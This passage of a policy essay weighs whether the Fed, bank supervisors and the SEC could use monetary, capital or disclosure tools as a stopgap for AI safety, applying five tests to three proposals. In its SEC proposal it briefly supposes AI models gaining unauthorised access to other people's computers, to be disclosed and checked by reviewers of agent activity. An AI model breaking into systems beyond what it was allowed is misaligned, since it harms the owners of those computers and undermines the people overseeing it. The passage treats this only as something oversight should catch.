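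Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in August 2022, then repealed or shortened many of them in July 2025. The United States still has no national carbon price. So the Fed's restraint did not lead to a lasting climate law, and legislators can leave a problem unsolved whether or not a central bank takes it on.

Europe does not provide a clean test of the opposite policy either. The EU's carbon market had been running since 2005, and its climate law also came before the tilt, so the ECB's actions can't show whether a central bank discourages legislators from acting. They are also a poor precedent for a stopgap, because the ECB supported a policy that already existed in law, whereas a financial tool for AI safety in the United States would have to stand in for a missing law.

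There is little sign that the tilt damaged the ECB's credibility on inflation. Euro-area inflation peaked at 10.6 percent in October 2022, the month the tilt began, and was close to 2 percent by mid-2025. But the tilt did not change the total amount of purchases, and the ECB never raised its interest rate to reduce emissions. The ECB's experience therefore gives some reassurance about small changes in which assets a central bank buys or accepts, but almost none about setting the policy rate for a second goal.

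### Five tests for a stopgap

A proposal should pass all five of these tests.

1. **Legal authority.** The institution has the power to use the tool for this purpose. Power to change a capital requirement for the sake of bank safety does not automatically include power to change it for the sake of AI safety.
2. **Known sign.** The best estimate is that the tool reduces danger on average, after counting the ways it could backfire. It may fail sometimes, as in Brainard's case, but an average effect near zero is a reason not to use it.
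3. **Tolerable side costs.** The proposal identifies who pays, and the expected gain in safety is worth that cost.
4. **No better tool in reach.** Officials could not do more with another tool in the same period. The alternatives include export controls, incident reporting and the terms on which the government buys AI services, as well as new laws.
5. **A stated end date.** The measure expires on a particular day unless someone with authority renews it, and sooner if a targeted rule replaces it. The Fed began large-scale bond purchases as a crisis measure in 2008, and it still owns trillions of dollars of bonds.

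Financial tools work slowly, so an emergency is a weak reason to waive the first test, though some defenders would do so. A rate rise takes a year or more to have its full effect on the economy, and a new capital requirement usually needs months of consultation. If a danger is too close for Congress to vote in time, these tools would probably be too slow as well.

The third test depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, so two people could apply it honestly and disagree. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can use it to justify almost any harmful side effect. The other tests partly protect against this, because assuming a larger catastrophe does not give an agency legal powers or make an uncertain effect positive.

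### Applying the tests

#### A higher policy rate

Suppose someone proposes that the Fed slow frontier AI by keeping its interest rate, for one year, half a percentage point above the level that inflation and employment require.

The proposal fails because the Fed lacks the authority to carry it out. None of the goals Congress has given the Fed covers AI safety, and US law has no equivalent of the ECB's duty to support general economic policies. Congress could add a goal, but a Congress willing to do that could also pass a rule aimed at AI.

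The rise would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the cost of a five-year loan and delay frontier AI by about one day. Whether it would help or harm safety is uncertain, since even a slight effect on testing or on which company leads could outweigh a day's delay. On the estimates used earlier, it would raise unemployment by about a quarter of a percentage point at its peak, or roughly 425,000 people. Someone who expects a large enough catastrophe might accept that, but the proposal also fails the fourth test, because export controls like those on two Anthropic models in June can be as quick and act directly on the models that worry officials, although their legal basis is doubtful.

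The proposal fails even though it has an end date. The Fed may still have good reason to raise its rate in December to control inflation. A small delay to AI would then be a side effect of a decision the Fed could justify by inflation alone.

#### A higher risk weight on data-centre loans

Suppose US bank supervisors consider doubling the risk weight on data-centre loans until Congress passes an AI safety law.

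Supervisors have the power to set capital requirements so that banks can survive losses. If they used that power for another goal and gave bank safety as a pretext, a US court could overturn the regulation. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected as pretextual the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

It is also unclear whether the tool would reduce risk or increase it. Banks might respond by turning away other borrowers, while the largest AI companies borrowed elsewhere. A discount for data centres that pass a safety test could also help to finance one that doesn't. Oehmke (2024) shows this effect for climate lending in *How Should Bank Capital Regulation Respond to Climate Change?*, where lower requirements on clean loans free up bank equity, which can then fund a dirty loan that the bank would otherwise have refused.

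The condition "until Congress passes a law" also fails the fifth test, because Congress may never pass one. There is also confusion about the goal. If data-centre loans are risky for banks, they will still be risky after an AI law takes effect, so a requirement based on bank safety should depend on expected losses, not on whether Congress has passed a law.

The supervisors should reject this version and ask separately whether the current risk weight covers the likely losses. If it does not, they can raise the weight under their existing powers without the stopgap argument.

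#### Incident reports to investors

Suppose the SEC required listed developers to report any incident in which one of their models gained unauthorised access to someone else's computers. Developers would also have to report how many hours of agent activity an independent reviewer had examined. The rule would expire after three years, or earlier if a federal incident-reporting law took effect.

This proposal has the best chance of passing. The SEC can require information to protect investors, and break-ins by a company's models can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. But the SEC's authority has limits. When the agency required companies to disclose climate risks and some emissions in March 2024, opponents sued. It suspended the rule within a month and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. An AI rule would be safer in court if the SEC confined it to incidents that matter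 financially and defended it on that basis. The public would then hear less about incidents that harm only people outside the company.

Evidence from mines suggests that the effect is positive when a company can reduce the harm it reports. The reviewed hours guard against developers searching less for incidents. Good reporting does not prove good conduct. Aubrechtová and colleagues note that the highest emitters tend to publish the best emissions data, apparently because investors watch them closely, so a score that rewarded disclosure too generously would have favoured polluters.

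The SEC rule's side effects are small. Developers would pay for the reviews, and the SEC could let them withhold technical details that would help attackers. A federal safety agency with the power to investigate incidents would be a better tool, but none is likely to be operating within the next few months. The SEC rule would supplement the incident reports that state laws require with regular, comparable figures available to the public, but it would miss developers that don't have to file reports with the SEC.

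The SEC should therefore consider the rule, with modest expectations. After three years, before renewing it, the SEC should compare the rate of incidents per reviewed hour at developers the rule covers with the rate at any it doesn't. It should also check whether insurers, customers or legislators have used the reports. If the rate has not fallen and nobody has used the reports, the SEC should let the rule expire.
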